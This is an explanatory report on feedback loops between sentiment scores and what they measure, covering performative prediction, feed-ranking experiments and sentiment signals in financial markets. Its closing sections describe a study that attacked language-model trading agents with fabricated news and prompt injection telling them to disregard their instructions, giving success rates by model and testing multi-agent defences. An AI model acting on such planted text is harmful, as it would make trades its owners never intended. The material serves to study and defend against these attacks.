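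Analysts usually check a model by comparing its predictions with what happened next. A self-fulfilling prediction passes this check partly because it caused the result. But if a forecast of angry posts leads a company to fix a fault in time, the posts never appear, and the forecast fails the check even though it was useful. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) therefore says accuracy may be "a paradoxical notion" when predictions determine what people do.

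The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this problem made economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy. In 1954, Herbert Simon showed that a published election forecast can come true even if it sways voters. His argument can be drawn as a graph with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting vote up the side, both from 0 to 100%. If the vote changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes, the line must meet the diagonal somewhere, where the forecast equals the vote it causes.

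### A loop that doubles the complaints

Suppose 20% of the posts about a company are negative when it makes no public response. The company then starts to respond every week, more visibly when the last reading was worse, and each response draws more complaints:

next week's share = 0.20 + 0.5 × this week's share

The negative share rises from 20% to 30%, 35% and then 37.5% in successive weeks. Each week it closes half the remaining gap to 40%, where it settles because 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.40. At that point, half of the negative share exists only because the company responds.

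Now suppose the company responds to a forecast of next week's share instead of the latest reading. A forecast of 40% would come true. A forecast of 20%, which would be correct if the company stayed silent, would lead to a share of 30% and look too low. If the analyst corrected the forecast each week to match the latest data, it would rise to 40% and stay there.

The 40% forecast is a stable point, meaning the model is the best fit to the data its own use produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because nothing in the new data contradicts the model.

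In general, the share settles at the starting share divided by (1 − factor), where the factor is 0.5 in this example. In the table, the starting share stays at 20% and only the factor changes.

| Factor | Share settles at | Weeks to come within one point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 26.7% | 2 |
| 0.50 | 40% | 5 |
| 0.70 | 66.7% | 11 |
| 0.75 | 80% | 15 |
| 0.80 | 100% | 20 |

Above 0.80, the formula gives a share of more than 100%, so it must stop applying at some point, perhaps because the company runs out of customers willing to complain. With a lower starting share, the factor can get closer to 1 before this happens. If only 2% of posts were negative without a response, the share would settle at 20% with a factor of 0.90, at 40% with 0.95 and at 100% with 0.98. A small error in estimating the factor would then cause a large error in predicting where the index will settle. If the factor were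 exactly 1, the share would rise by two points every week until it hit a limit.

A response can also calm people, which makes the factor negative. If next week's share is 0.60 − 0.5 × this week's share, readings that start at 20% move to 50%, 35% and 42.5%, and again settle at 40%. If next week's share is instead 0.80 − this week's share, the readings alternate between 20% and 60% forever.

Classification errors can become real complaints through the same loop. Suppose the company responds to the measured share of negative posts, using a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80. If the classifier's specificity is 0.90, the share of posts that are actually negative settles at 38.5%. That share rises to 42.9% if specificity is 0.80, because the extra false alarms prompt stronger responses, which draw more complaints. People who labelled the posts at that stage would correctly find 42.9% of them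 negative, but they couldn't tell from their labels that false alarms had raised the figure.

Smoothing the index would make the share climb more slowly but to the same level, because a smoothed index catches up once the share stops changing. To lower that level, the company has to reduce the factor. If replying privately to most complaints cut the factor from 0.5 to 0.25, the share would settle at 26.7% instead of 40%.

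### When retraining reaches a stable point

Many organizations retrain their models regularly on new data, which partly reflect how people reacted to the previous model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the condition under which repeated retraining is certain to reach a single stable point:

ε < γ / β

Here ε is how far the data shift when the model's settings change by one unit. The constant γ measures how sharply the model's error curves upward around the best settings, and β measures how much the slope of that curve changes when the data shift. If people react weakly enough to changes in the model that εβ/γ is below 1, retraining settles, and each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most that ratio. In the company's loop, which uses squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is 0.5, so the distance halves every week.

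The guarantee requires an error curve with a single bowl-shaped minimum, which large neural networks generally lack. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) still describes this condition as standard. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that models that update continuously also converge to stability if their average error over time is almost as low as that of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight.

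A forecast can be stable and still score worse than another forecast. Suppose the company scores its forecast by the squared error on each post, counting a negative post as 1 and any other post as 0. At the stable forecast of 40%, the average squared error is 0.24. A forecast of 0% would prompt no response, so 20% of posts would be negative and the average squared error would be 0.20. The 0% forecast underestimates the share of negative posts but scores better because posts are easier to predict when fewer of them are negative.

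Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this kind of improvement steering and distinguish it from learning, which means fitting the data as they are. An organization with enough influence over a conversation can reduce its model's error by steering the conversation, without understanding people any better. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however strongly the predictions affect them, but that such predictions are often undesirable. The company's 40% forecast is an example, because it is exactly right but comes with twice as many negative posts.

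### Journalists who report posts as public opinion

Outside these constructed examples, most of the evidence concerns one link of the loop at a time. One link is the decision to treat what people post as news. *Watching the Democratic debate tonight* (McGregor, 2019) summarises a study of 385 news stories about the 2016 US presidential election, all of which used social media to represent public opinion. Nearly 75% used posts or figures from the platforms to illustrate who was ahead or behind.

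McGregor also interviewed 18 of the journalists. Several said they used Dataminr, a service that highlights tweets attracting attention, to decide what to cover. Many started with an idea for a story and then looked for posts to illustrate it. James Hohmann of *The Washington Post* said he could declare Bernie Sanders the winner of a debate the next morning based on online mentions. Such a count is weak evidence of who persuaded voters, as the German campaign of 2013 showed.

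The interviews are good evidence that measured attention influenced what some journalists covered. But McGregor selected only stories that used social media, so the 75% does not measure how common the practice was in election coverage overall. The full study, *Social Media as Public Opinion*, also did not test whether the stories changed what readers thought or posted.

### Legislators who follow their supporters

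In *Who Leads?*, Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019) examined whether members of the US Congress take up topics before or after the public does. They collected 651,116 tweets that members sent in 2013 and 2014, and about 45 million from four groups of users: supporters of each of the two parties, the attentive public and the general public. Party supporters followed at least three members of Congress from one party and none from the other. The attentive public followed at least one of five major news outlets, and the general public was a random sample of US users.

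Software sorted the tweets into topics, and the researchers kept 46 political issues, such as gun violence and student debt. They used each group's attention over the previous seven days to predict every group's attention the next day. The table shows the predicted response in Congress when a group's attention to an issue rises by ten percentage points for one day. The figures are approximate totals of the extra attention over 15 days, in percentage points.

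| Group whose attention rises | Democrats in Congress | Republicans in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Own party's supporters | 3 | 3 |
| Other party's supporters | 2.5 | 2 |
| Attentive public | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| General public | 2 | 1.5 |

Barberá and colleagues conclude that members rarely follow the general public. The table alone supports a milder conclusion, since members respond to the general public half to two thirds as much as they respond to supporters. Their better argument is that most people pay so little attention to politics that a ten-point rise among the general public is unlikely.

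Influence also ran the other way, but more weakly. When Republicans in Congress raised their attention to an issue by ten points, their supporters' attention rose by about 1.25. By a rough calculation, a ten-point rise among Republican supporters would lead to a three-point rise among Republicans in Congress, which would then raise the supporters' attention by less than half a point, so the feedback would soon die out. However, members of Congress make large shifts in attention more often than the public does, so their total influence may be greater than this calculation implies.

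Barberá and colleagues stress that their study is descriptive. Legislators and supporters may both be reacting to the same event, and shifts in media coverage predicted later shifts in every group's attention more strongly than the groups' attention predicted media coverage. The study measured topics, not sentiment or stance, and does not show whether any legislator acted on a score.

### Political parties after Facebook's ranking change

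In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would rank posts by "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the scoring from internal documents. A like was worth one point, a reaction such as an angry face five, and a substantial comment 30, so ten substantial comments added three times as much to a post's score as 100 likes. Although the score measured engagement rather than sentiment, it rewarded posts that made people argue.

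Political parties in several countries told Facebook that they had noticed the change in its ranking. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks drew the most engagement. One explanation in the report was that "you use what works". BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained that the ranking created pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

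These accounts are good evidence that people who wrote for the platform believed the score rewarded hostility, and the Polish estimate fits a feedback loop in which the score changes what people write. But nobody reports having counted that party's posts, and parties and publishers both had an interest in blaming Facebook. Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. A stronger test would have people label the tone of each party's posts before and after the change, on Facebook and on a platform whose ranking stayed the same.

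Macdonald, Russell and Hua, in *Negative Sentiment and Congressional Cue-Taking on Social Media*, used a lexicon to score Facebook posts by 2020 candidates for the US House of Representatives, and users' replies, for sentiment. More negative posts got more engagement and more negative replies. A feedback loop would produce this pattern, but candidates may also have written negatively about events that would have angered people anyway.

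The other study, by Kevin Reuning and colleagues, was about how far posts spread. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that total shares of local Republican parties' posts doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties in the first half of 2019, although the Democrats posted more often. The researchers think Facebook's ranking may have caused this, but say the cause is hard to establish. Their result does not show that either party changed its tone.

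### What experiments on feeds have found

Experiments can separate the effect of a ranking from other things happening at the same time. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the posts people saw under Twitter's engagement-based ranking with those in a chronological feed. The ranking amplified emotional posts that were hostile to the other political side. The audit measured how ranking by engagement affects which posts people see, but did not test whether opinions or later posts changed.

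A 2025 experiment by Piccardi and colleagues tested whether the posts people see affect how they feel about the opposing party. During the 2024 election campaign, they altered the feeds of 1,256 American users of X. The Decoder reports that filtering out posts with antidemocratic attitudes and partisan hostility reduced people's dislike of the opposing party, while amplifying such posts increased it. After ten days, the reduction was 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale, similar to the change usually seen in the United States over about three years.

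Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer test with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X. For six months, a browser extension used one of five new rankings to change what most of them saw, while a control group kept the platforms' own rankings. All five new rankings used language-model classifiers to pick out posts, so this is the experiment closest to automated scoring of tone. One of them moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up and insults and moral outrage down.

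Across the five rankings, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees out of 100. People felt slightly warmer towards the other side and slightly cooler towards their own. Three of the ten planned outcomes changed significantly: polarization, time spent on the platforms and reported experiences, which got slightly worse. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy between parties or support for political violence. If the rankings had no effect on any of ten independent outcomes, at least one would still pass the usual 5% test about 40% of the time. But all five rankings moved polarization in the same direction, and the size of the effect is close to that in the earlier experiment.

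Other experiments found no detectable effect on political attitudes, including polarization. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, and in separate tests removed reshared posts or reduced content from like-minded sources.

In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Neither switch affected polarization or party identification.

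The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after it was switched off. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off could therefore miss its earlier effects. This cannot fully explain the null results at Meta, because Piccardi and colleagues and Stray and colleagues changed attitudes among people who had used ranked feeds for years. They targeted the tone or type of posts more directly than a chronological feed does, which may matter more.

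The result on X also shows a weakness in the company's formula, which assumes that complaints fall back to 20% as soon as the responses stop. If a response leads critics to follow one another, some of the extra complaints will continue after the responses stop. *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026) cites mathematical work on populations like this, whose reaction depends on both their current state and the latest model.

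Stray and colleagues also point out that they changed the feeds of individual users, not of everyone on a platform, so they could not measure what would happen if politicians and journalists began to write for the new ranking. They expect this would reduce polarization further, but nobody has tested it.

### A complete loop in the laboratory

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,534 Americans online for the experiment in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. For each of four topics, participants saw ten articles about the same event from outlets across the political spectrum, clicked on one, and could then say whether they would like or share it. Their choices moved articles up or down the ranking that later participants saw.

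In one version, everyone saw the same list and only clicks counted. In the other, left-wing, centrist and right-wing participants had separate lists, and a like or share counted as 100 extra clicks. Each topic had three independent lists per version, with about 250 participants per list.

An earlier round with 432 people measured the habits that drive the loop. People clicked more often on articles that matched their views. Those with extreme views liked or shared about half of what they clicked, compared with 30 to 40% for moderates and centrists. An article was about 9% more likely to get a click than the one just below it, so the top article would be about twice as likely to get a click as the tenth. When likes and shares count heavily in the ranking, people with extreme views therefore push their favourite articles up, and more moderate people on the same side then see those articles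 first.

With separate lists and rewarded likes, both left-wing and right-wing participants clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side and about 15 to 20% less often on centrist articles. Centrists' clicks did not change significantly. Extreme right-wing articles averaged position 3.2 on the right-wing lists and 7.7 on the shared lists. In simulations based on the same habits, the lists stabilised after 200 to 300 participants, much as the company's index settled at 40%.

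This is strong evidence that reactions and rankings can reinforce each other, although the experiment changed two things at once and cannot show how much each contributed. With only three lists per version for each topic, the statistical tests also rely on treating clicks, or groups of clicks, from the same list as independent evidence. More importantly for sentiment measurement, the experiment recorded only what participants chose to read and whether they would like or share it. Participants wrote nothing, and D'Ignazi and colleagues did not measure whether their opinions changed.

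None of these studies traces a real sentiment index from the score to a decision and then to a change in what people write. The published accounts of the Cracker Barrel affair do not either, since they mention no score. Organizations that use such an index could measure this feedback themselves, because they control how they respond to the score.

### Withholding the response at random

Suppose the company has 200 local pages, each with its own weekly index, and every index has settled at 40% negative. The company responds every week and the indexes stay flat, so its managers may think the responses have no effect. They can test this by making no public response for a week on 100 pages chosen at random.

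| | This week | Next week |
|---|---|---|
| 100 pages with a response | 40% | 40% |
| 100 pages without one | 40% | 20% |

The responses account for 20 points of the negative share. A 40% reading prompted them, so the factor in the loop is 20 / 40 = 0.5. If the weekly shares of individual pages typically varied by 15 points around their average, the 20-point difference would have a margin of error of about four points, and the factor would be between 0.4 and 0.6.

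Choosing at random which pages get a response matters because companies usually respond when the index is unusually high, and such readings tend to fall the following week even if nobody does anything. A company that responded at 50% and then saw 45% might credit its response with a five-point improvement, even if the index would have fallen to 35% without it. Pages left alone at random show what would have happened without a response. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes deploying a predictive model as a causal intervention, so deployment calls for the same kind of test as a medicine.

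The comparison will understate the effect if customers of the silent pages see the responses elsewhere. Choosing whole regions at random, instead of single pages, reduces this problem. A company with one national account can choose weeks at random, but a response in one week may affect the next. Longer periods without a response would show whether the effects of responding persist, as those of X's algorithm did.

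A response can also raise the share of negative posts by prompting existing critics to post, without changing anyone's opinion. The company should therefore survey random samples of customers in both groups. It should also have people label posts from both groups without knowing which group each post came from, in case the response provokes sarcasm or new slang that the classifier misreads.

A company running such a test can delay a public statement about its logo, but it must not withhold responses such as safety warnings or refunds it owes customers. In most cases, it can solve each customer's problem privately and vary only its public response.

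An organization that cannot randomise can at least record every score, the action that followed and the date. If it responds whenever the index passes 30%, it can compare what happened after readings just above and just below that limit, when conditions were probably similar. This comparison requires many readings near the limit, and it shows the effect of a response only for those readings. It would fail if staff sometimes adjusted the limit or the search terms to avoid responding.

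## Evidence from financial markets

Exchanges time-stamp every trade and news services time-stamp every headline, so researchers can see how a share price moved in the seconds after software scored an article. Markets also provide a blunt test of whether a sentiment score is useful, because an investor who keeps trading on a useless score loses money.

### What sentiment scores predict

In the classic 2007 study *Giving Content to Investor Sentiment*, the economist Paul Tetlock used the general-purpose Harvard dictionary to score a daily *Wall Street Journal* column about the stock market from 1984 to 1999. When a column was one standard deviation gloomier than usual, the Dow Jones index returned about 0.08 percentage points less the next day. The index recovered most of that loss within a week.

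Because prices recovered, the gloomy columns probably contained little that investors didn't already know, even though they moved prices for a few days. If the columns had contained new facts about what companies were worth, prices should have stayed down. The effect is also hard to profit from. On $10,000 of shares, 0.08 percentage points is $8, and an investor who pays more than that to buy and sell will lose money even if the prediction is right on average.

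The best-known claim about social media comes from Bollen, Mao and Zeng's *Twitter mood predicts the stock market* (2011). They scored nearly ten million tweets from 2008 for moods such as calm and happiness, then combined the scores with past prices to forecast whether the Dow would rise or fall. The forecast that included the calm score was right on 86.7% of days.

The test covered only 15 trading days in December 2008, so 86.7% accuracy means 13 correct predictions. Predictions from past prices alone were right on 11 days. A method that is right 11 times in 15 on average would get at least 13 right about one time in five by luck. Bollen and colleagues also tried other moods and combinations of moods, and calm gave the best result. In *Shy of the Character Limit* (2017), Lachanski and Pav rebuilt the calm score and found no reliable forecasting power outside the original period. They didn't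 have the original mood program, so they couldn't repeat the study exactly, but a two-day improvement that disappears in other data is a poor basis for trading.

Language models have produced stronger results on news. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, first released in 2023, Lopez-Lira and Tang asked ChatGPT whether headlines were good or bad news for a company's shares. They used headlines published after the model's training data ended, so that data could not have included the returns that followed. The answers helped predict returns after the market's first reaction, especially for small companies and bad news. Small companies' shares cost more to trade, which reduces the gain.

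Lopez-Lira and Tang also found that the returns from this strategy fell as language models spread. One would expect this if more investors were reading the same headlines with the same kind of software, because they would buy sooner and the price would adjust before anyone who waited until the next morning could profit as much. A decline over a few years is weak evidence for this explanation, because market conditions changed over the same period. But similar declines are common. In 2016, McLean and Pontiff examined 97 published ways of predicting share returns. Compared with the period each original study covered, returns were 26% lower between the end of that period and the study's publication, and 58% lower after publication. The first drop suggests that some of the original results were due to luck, and the further drop suggests that investors began using the published methods.

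### A Reddit index at the European Central Bank

A recent index uses posts by retail investors, private individuals who trade with their own money. In *When the crowd speaks*, a 2026 European Central Bank working paper, Wagner and Metzler used ChatGPT-5.1 to label more than eight million Reddit posts about investing and cryptocurrency, written between 2015 and April 2026. They also tried FinBERT, but it labelled too many posts neutral and missed irony, slang and humour.

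Each post counts in proportion to the logarithm of its upvotes plus comments. A post with 1,000 reactions therefore counts three times as much as one with 10, not 100 times as much, which limits how far a single popular post (or a batch of bought upvotes) can move the index. Wagner and Metzler then compare each day's positive and negative totals with those of the past year:

standardised total = (today's total − past year's average) / past year's standard deviation

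Suppose the positive total for one day is 500, against an average of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. Its standardised value is 2. If the negative total is 320, against an average of 300 and a standard deviation of 40, its standardised value is 0.5, and the index is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. A high index means that the day was cheerful compared with the past year, so a mildly gloomy day after a long slump could appear optimistic.

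When the Reddit sentiment index rises, the S&P 500, the main stock index of large US companies, tends to return more the next day. The relationship is statistically significant and stronger when the market is falling. Wagner and Metzler control for the effect of earlier prices on mood, which matters because people write cheerful posts after their shares go up. They interpret the result as a sign that the mood on Reddit partly influences trading.

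Statistical significance means that a relationship of this size would be unlikely to arise by chance, but the relationship may still be too small to cover the cost of the trades. ChatGPT-5.1 also labelled many posts from years that its training data cover, a weakness that Lopez-Lira and Tang avoided. A model trained on text about how the GameStop rally of 2021 ended might score a hopeful post from the week before differently. This risk is smaller here because Wagner and Metzler asked for the tone of a post, not a forecast.

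### What retail investors do when the mood is good

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the European Union's markets regulator, had already found a very short-term correlation between social media activity and share returns in *Social media sentiment impact on EU equity prices* (2024). In October 2026 it looked at the investors themselves. ESMA's *Social media sentiment and retail trading behaviour* (2026) reports two patterns:

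- When sentiment is positive, retail investors make money on the shares they sell, and they sell more than they buy.
- When opinions diverge, they lose money on the shares they sell, and they buy more than they sell.

ESMA suggests that investors may be taking their profits too early, just as the outlook improves. Both correlations could appear even if no investor read the posts. A rising share price produces cheerful posts and lets owners sell at a profit. Disappointing results start arguments online and lower the price, so those who sell take a loss while others buy what looks like a bargain.

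The first pattern fits poorly with the explanation that Wagner and Metzler prefer. If cheerful posts raise prices because retail investors act on them, those investors should be buying more than they sell on cheerful days, but ESMA finds the opposite. The two studies cover different markets and may measure different moments, so they don't contradict each other outright. Professional investors could be buying instead, or the Reddit posts could reflect news that everyone is trading on. A social media outage would provide a better test, because it stops the posts for reasons unrelated to share prices.

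Some of the harm to retail investors doesn't depend on sentiment scores. ESMA notes that social media set off a second jump in GameStop's share price in 2024, and that retail investors then made large losses. It also cites a 300% rise during 2025 in US complaints about fake investment groups, whose organisers push up the price of a little-traded share and sell their own holdings to the members.

### RavenPack's mistakes as a natural experiment

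When a share price rises after a good score, the news rather than the score might have caused the rise. To separate the two effects, researchers need cases where the score does not match the news. Von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2020), in *First to “Read” the News*, found such cases in the errors of RavenPack, a company whose software scores Dow Jones newswire articles and sends the results to traders.

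RavenPack gives each article a sentiment score for every company it mentions, from 0 for very bad news to 100 for very good. A separate relevance score, also from 0 to 100, measures how much the article matters to that company. A bank that advises on a takeover might get a relevance of about 20, while the buyer gets 100. The scores reach subscribers about 0.3 seconds after the article. In their October 2015 draft, von Beschwitz and colleagues show that share prices move after articles with a relevance of at least 90 and hardly react to the others.

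The company launched its first version in April 2009 and released improved ones in June 2011 and September 2012. It also ran each new version on old articles, so Von Beschwitz and colleagues could compare the score traders had received in, say, 2010 with the more accurate score the later software gave the same article. The two scores differed for 24,963 articles, about 3% of the sample, according to a summary the researchers published in July 2015.

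| Later, better score | Score traders received | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Relevant | Reaction to news with a correct score |
| Relevant | Not relevant | Reaction to similar news that the software missed |
| Not relevant | Relevant | Reaction to a mistaken score |

The first two rows contain similar news, so a difference between them should come from the score. Prices reacted faster when RavenPack had marked the article relevant. In the 2015 draft, the first five seconds accounted for 1.3 percentage points more of the two-minute price reaction, an increase of about a tenth over the average share. Trading was also more concentrated in those five seconds, and prices moved in the direction of RavenPack's sentiment score.

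Articles in the third row also moved prices, although they had little to do with the company. According to the draft, the market began to correct the mistake after 30 seconds. The draft compares these movements to miniature flash crashes, which are sudden falls that quickly reverse. The published version describes them more mildly, as small distortions that the market corrects quickly.

Articles that RavenPack marked relevant might have differed from the ones it missed in some way that traders could see for themselves. Von Beschwitz and colleagues checked this with articles from before April 2009, which the software had scored but whose scores nobody could buy at the time. They found no significant difference between the two groups. The difference appeared when RavenPack began selling the scores, which is strong evidence that the scores caused it.

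Reactions were faster, but the stock also became harder to trade without moving its price in the first five seconds after a correctly marked article. A dealer who offers to buy and sell risks trading with someone who has already seen the score, and can reduce that risk by offering worse prices or fewer shares. Sellers without the software may therefore receive less for their shares.

Traders also seem to have adjusted how much they trusted RavenPack. In the draft, its scores had almost twice the effect on five-second returns in industries where their recent accuracy was one standard deviation higher. The effect was greatest for press releases. The 2018 version attributes this to press releases being timelier and easier for software to interpret, while the 2020 version attributes it to the software's ability to filter out their positive spin. If the 2020 explanation is right, RavenPack was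 partly correcting for the kind of spin that companies also put on their filings.

The study covers only one provider in the early years of this market, and it leaves out funds that built their own software. It also relies on mistakes about relevance, so it doesn't show whether giving a relevant article the wrong tone would do more or less damage.

It also does not establish who corrected the mistakes. In their 2015 summary, von Beschwitz and colleagues suggest that algorithms overreacted and people then corrected prices. CAIA's *Inaccurate News Analytics*, a commentary from an association for investment professionals, points out that 30 seconds is also long enough for a better algorithm to spot and profit from the error. If people made the corrections, markets will become more fragile as machines take over more of the trading, but if better algorithms made them, the danger is that too many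 machines will share the same flaw.

### When the software gets the tone wrong

FinBERT has a flaw that could affect many users in the same way. In the test by Cioboata and Bildea that included the postal headline, it gave a sentence the same label about nine times in ten after a key financial term was replaced with its opposite. They started with 657 sentences from news articles and financial tweets. Gemini 2.5 Flash selected the 317 suitable ones and replaced the terms.

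Cioboata and Bildea write that FinBERT was easiest to deceive when the original sentence was positive, but their counts suggest the opposite. The label stayed the same for 94 of the 100 sentences FinBERT had first marked negative (94%) and 191 of the 213 it had first marked positive (90%), a difference that could be due to chance. The sentences were all in English, and Cioboata and Bildea describe no check of the altered versions by human readers.

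The test also includes no trades, which limits it as evidence about manipulation. A fund might combine FinBERT's label with prices and other news, and a trader who read the altered headline would understand it. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes a study by Rizvani and colleagues that did link wrong labels to trading returns. The researchers altered one day of headlines in ways that people would not notice and fed them to nine sentiment models inside a simulated trading system. Annual returns fell by up to 17.7 percentage points.

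The result probably matters more for news that no one has tampered with. Companies report that their losses fell or their costs rose, and a program that reacts mainly to the verb will misread those sentences.

### Two false reports that moved the market

On 23 April 2013, hackers calling themselves the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House. Wang and Saxena cite an estimate that the S&P 500 lost $136 billion, roughly 1% of its value, within three minutes. Prices recovered within minutes, once the agency and the White House denied the report.

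Share prices had been falling for days because of President Trump's new tariffs when a false report of good news spread on 7 April 2025. That morning a television interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, about a 90-day pause in the tariffs, and he gave a noncommittal answer. Accounts on X then claimed Hassett had said Trump was considering a pause. The business channel CNBC showed the claim on screen, and Reuters published it based on CNBC's report. The value of US shares swung by $2.4 trillion in ten minutes, and prices dropped again after the White House called the report false.

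The headline did not cause all of that swing. Prices had begun to rise before the first known post on X, perhaps because some investors had heard the interview or because the market was already volatile. Two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries, and the S&P 500 closed 9.5% higher. Investors who bought because they mistakenly believed the earlier report had therefore correctly judged how such news would affect prices.

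Nobody knows how much of the trading on either day came from algorithms. After the 2013 tweet, some commentators blamed software that reads the news, while others thought people were mainly responsible. Three minutes is long enough for a person to see a headline and sell, so the speed doesn't settle the question. In 2025, people in two newsrooms also decided to repeat the claim. RavenPack's mistakes are much better evidence about machines, even though they moved prices far less.

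### Fabricated news and trading agents

In 2013, software typically turned a headline into a score, which a separate program used to decide on a trade. A single trading agent built on a large language model can read the news alongside prices and decide whether to buy, sell or hold. The US broker Robinhood now lets customers connect such agents to their accounts, and Interactive Brokers and Public.com have followed.

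Wang and Saxena tested how easily false news changes a trading agent's decisions. Their main agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024. For each of 15 US stocks, the agent made a decision based on real market data and ordinary news. The researchers then added one fabricated news item and asked again. They counted the fabricated item as successful if the agent changed its action or the number of shares.

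The agent changed its decision in 62% of the 3,750 runs that included false information. Wang and Saxena also tried prompt injection, adding text that tells the model to disregard its instructions, which worked in only 14% of 3,000 runs. The rate is 16% without one of the four kinds of injected instruction, which was meant to make the agent misuse tools it didn't have. The decision never changed when the researchers repeated the original request 150 times with nothing added, so random variation can't explain the results.

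The difference makes sense because an order to ignore its instructions conflicts with the agent's task, whereas a report of trouble at a company is the kind of information it is supposed to act on. In a further test with fabricated events, false reports about regulators worked on this agent 67% of the time, compared with 26% for vague claims about the mood around a stock.

Better models helped less than one might hope:

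| Test | Model | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Five strong items, five stocks | GPT-4o-mini | 65% |
| | GPT-4o | 44% |
| | GPT-5 | 45% |
| Twelve strong items mixed into the news, three stocks | GPT-4o-mini | 60% |
| | GPT-4.1-mini | 70% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% |

Wang and Saxena chose these items because the items had already succeeded against GPT-4o-mini, so the rates don't apply to false news in general. In most tests, including the main one, a marker labeled the added text as adversarial. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every marked item but changed its decision 46% of the time when the same items looked like ordinary headlines, so a company that tested it only with marked items would have missed the problem.

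None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, which may be more sceptical. But greater intelligence can't fully solve the problem, because an agent that sees only the text can't check whether an event took place. GPT-4o rejected fake technical indicators that contradicted the real ones it was given, but invented events changed its decision 93% of the time.

An attacker can use false items to choose the direction of an agent's trades, but whether those trades lose money depends on the market. The simulated agent had $10,000 of its own and could borrow another $10,000, and one false item led it to trade about $16,000 of stock. A single item had little effect on the final balance compared with ordinary market movements. When the researchers repeated a bullish item throughout a two-month simulation, the six accounts ended an average of $1,309 better off than without it, mostly because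 one stock rose sharply. Bearish items cost an average of $309.

The experiment covers only US stocks and English-language news, and no genuine coverage contradicted the added reports. In reality, a company would deny a serious false report, perhaps within minutes, and an agent that reads the denial might reverse its trade.

### Herding by machine readers

One agent's mistake barely moves a share price, but the risk grows when many agents read the same feed, use similar models and make the same mistake within the same few seconds.

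If 1,000 traders each misread one headline in ten, and their mistakes are independent, about 100 of them trade the wrong way on any given headline, and almost never more than 130. The other 900 or so are available to take the opposite side. If all 1,000 instead use the same model on the same feed, with the same one-in-ten error rate, they all read most headlines correctly but all trade the wrong way together on about one in ten. The average number of mistakes is the same, but the market now faces an occasional rush with few people on the other side.

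If each of those traders moved $16,000, as Wang and Saxena's agent did, together they would move $16 million. That would barely affect the price of a heavily traded stock such as Apple, but it could move a small company's share price a long way. Dealers are also likely to be less willing to trade during such a rush, as the RavenPack study found they were after articles that its software marked relevant.

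Wang and Saxena argue that thousands of agents already share feeds and models, but they did not count the agents, and their simulation leaves out the effect of the agents' trades on prices. They found that false news fooled four models from three companies, which supports the idea that agents make the same mistakes. However, all four models received the same news and much the same task, so the test probably makes agents look more alike than they are.

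Other results from the same study suggest that real agents would herd less than the 1,000 identical ones. The success rate on one set of items was 28% with a cautious setting and 70% with an aggressive one. Agents that had been about to hold changed their decisions 68% of the time, compared with 48% for those about to buy, though the two groups were looking at different stocks. Agents whose owners choose different settings and hold different shares will therefore not all react the same way. The danger of herding is greatest for shares that few people own and for products that put every customer on the same default setting.

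### Checking the source and limiting the trade

Filtering out suspicious text works badly as a defence here. In one test, removing the named source or the urgent tone from a false report cut its success from 100% to 0%. But genuine breaking news has these features too, so a filter that blocked such reports would also block the news the agent is meant to trade on. Adding more ordinary news didn't help either in a small test with three stocks, where false items still succeeded every time among up to 240 other headlines.

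Wang and Saxena did get a large improvement by dividing the work among several agents:

| Arrangement | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| One agent | 75% |
| News analyst, then risk reviewer, then trader | 28% |
| Three separate analysts, then a summariser, then trader | 9% |
| Three analysts who debate, then trader | 74% |

The summariser compared the false report with the other analysts' assessments and passed on a cautious account, and the trader usually declined to act on it. Debate did not protect against the false report because the analysts persuaded each other to agree. The test used only one item of each of five types on eight stocks, and the extra steps take time that a fast trader may not have.

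Wang and Saxena also propose checks on where a report came from, known as provenance checks, but did not test them. The two historical false reports show how three such checks would probably have fared:

| Check | AP tweet, 2013 | Tariff headline, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Did a trusted outlet publish it? | Fooled, because the account was real | Fooled once CNBC and Reuters carried it |
| Did two outlets publish it? | Stops it | Fooled, because Reuters relied on CNBC |
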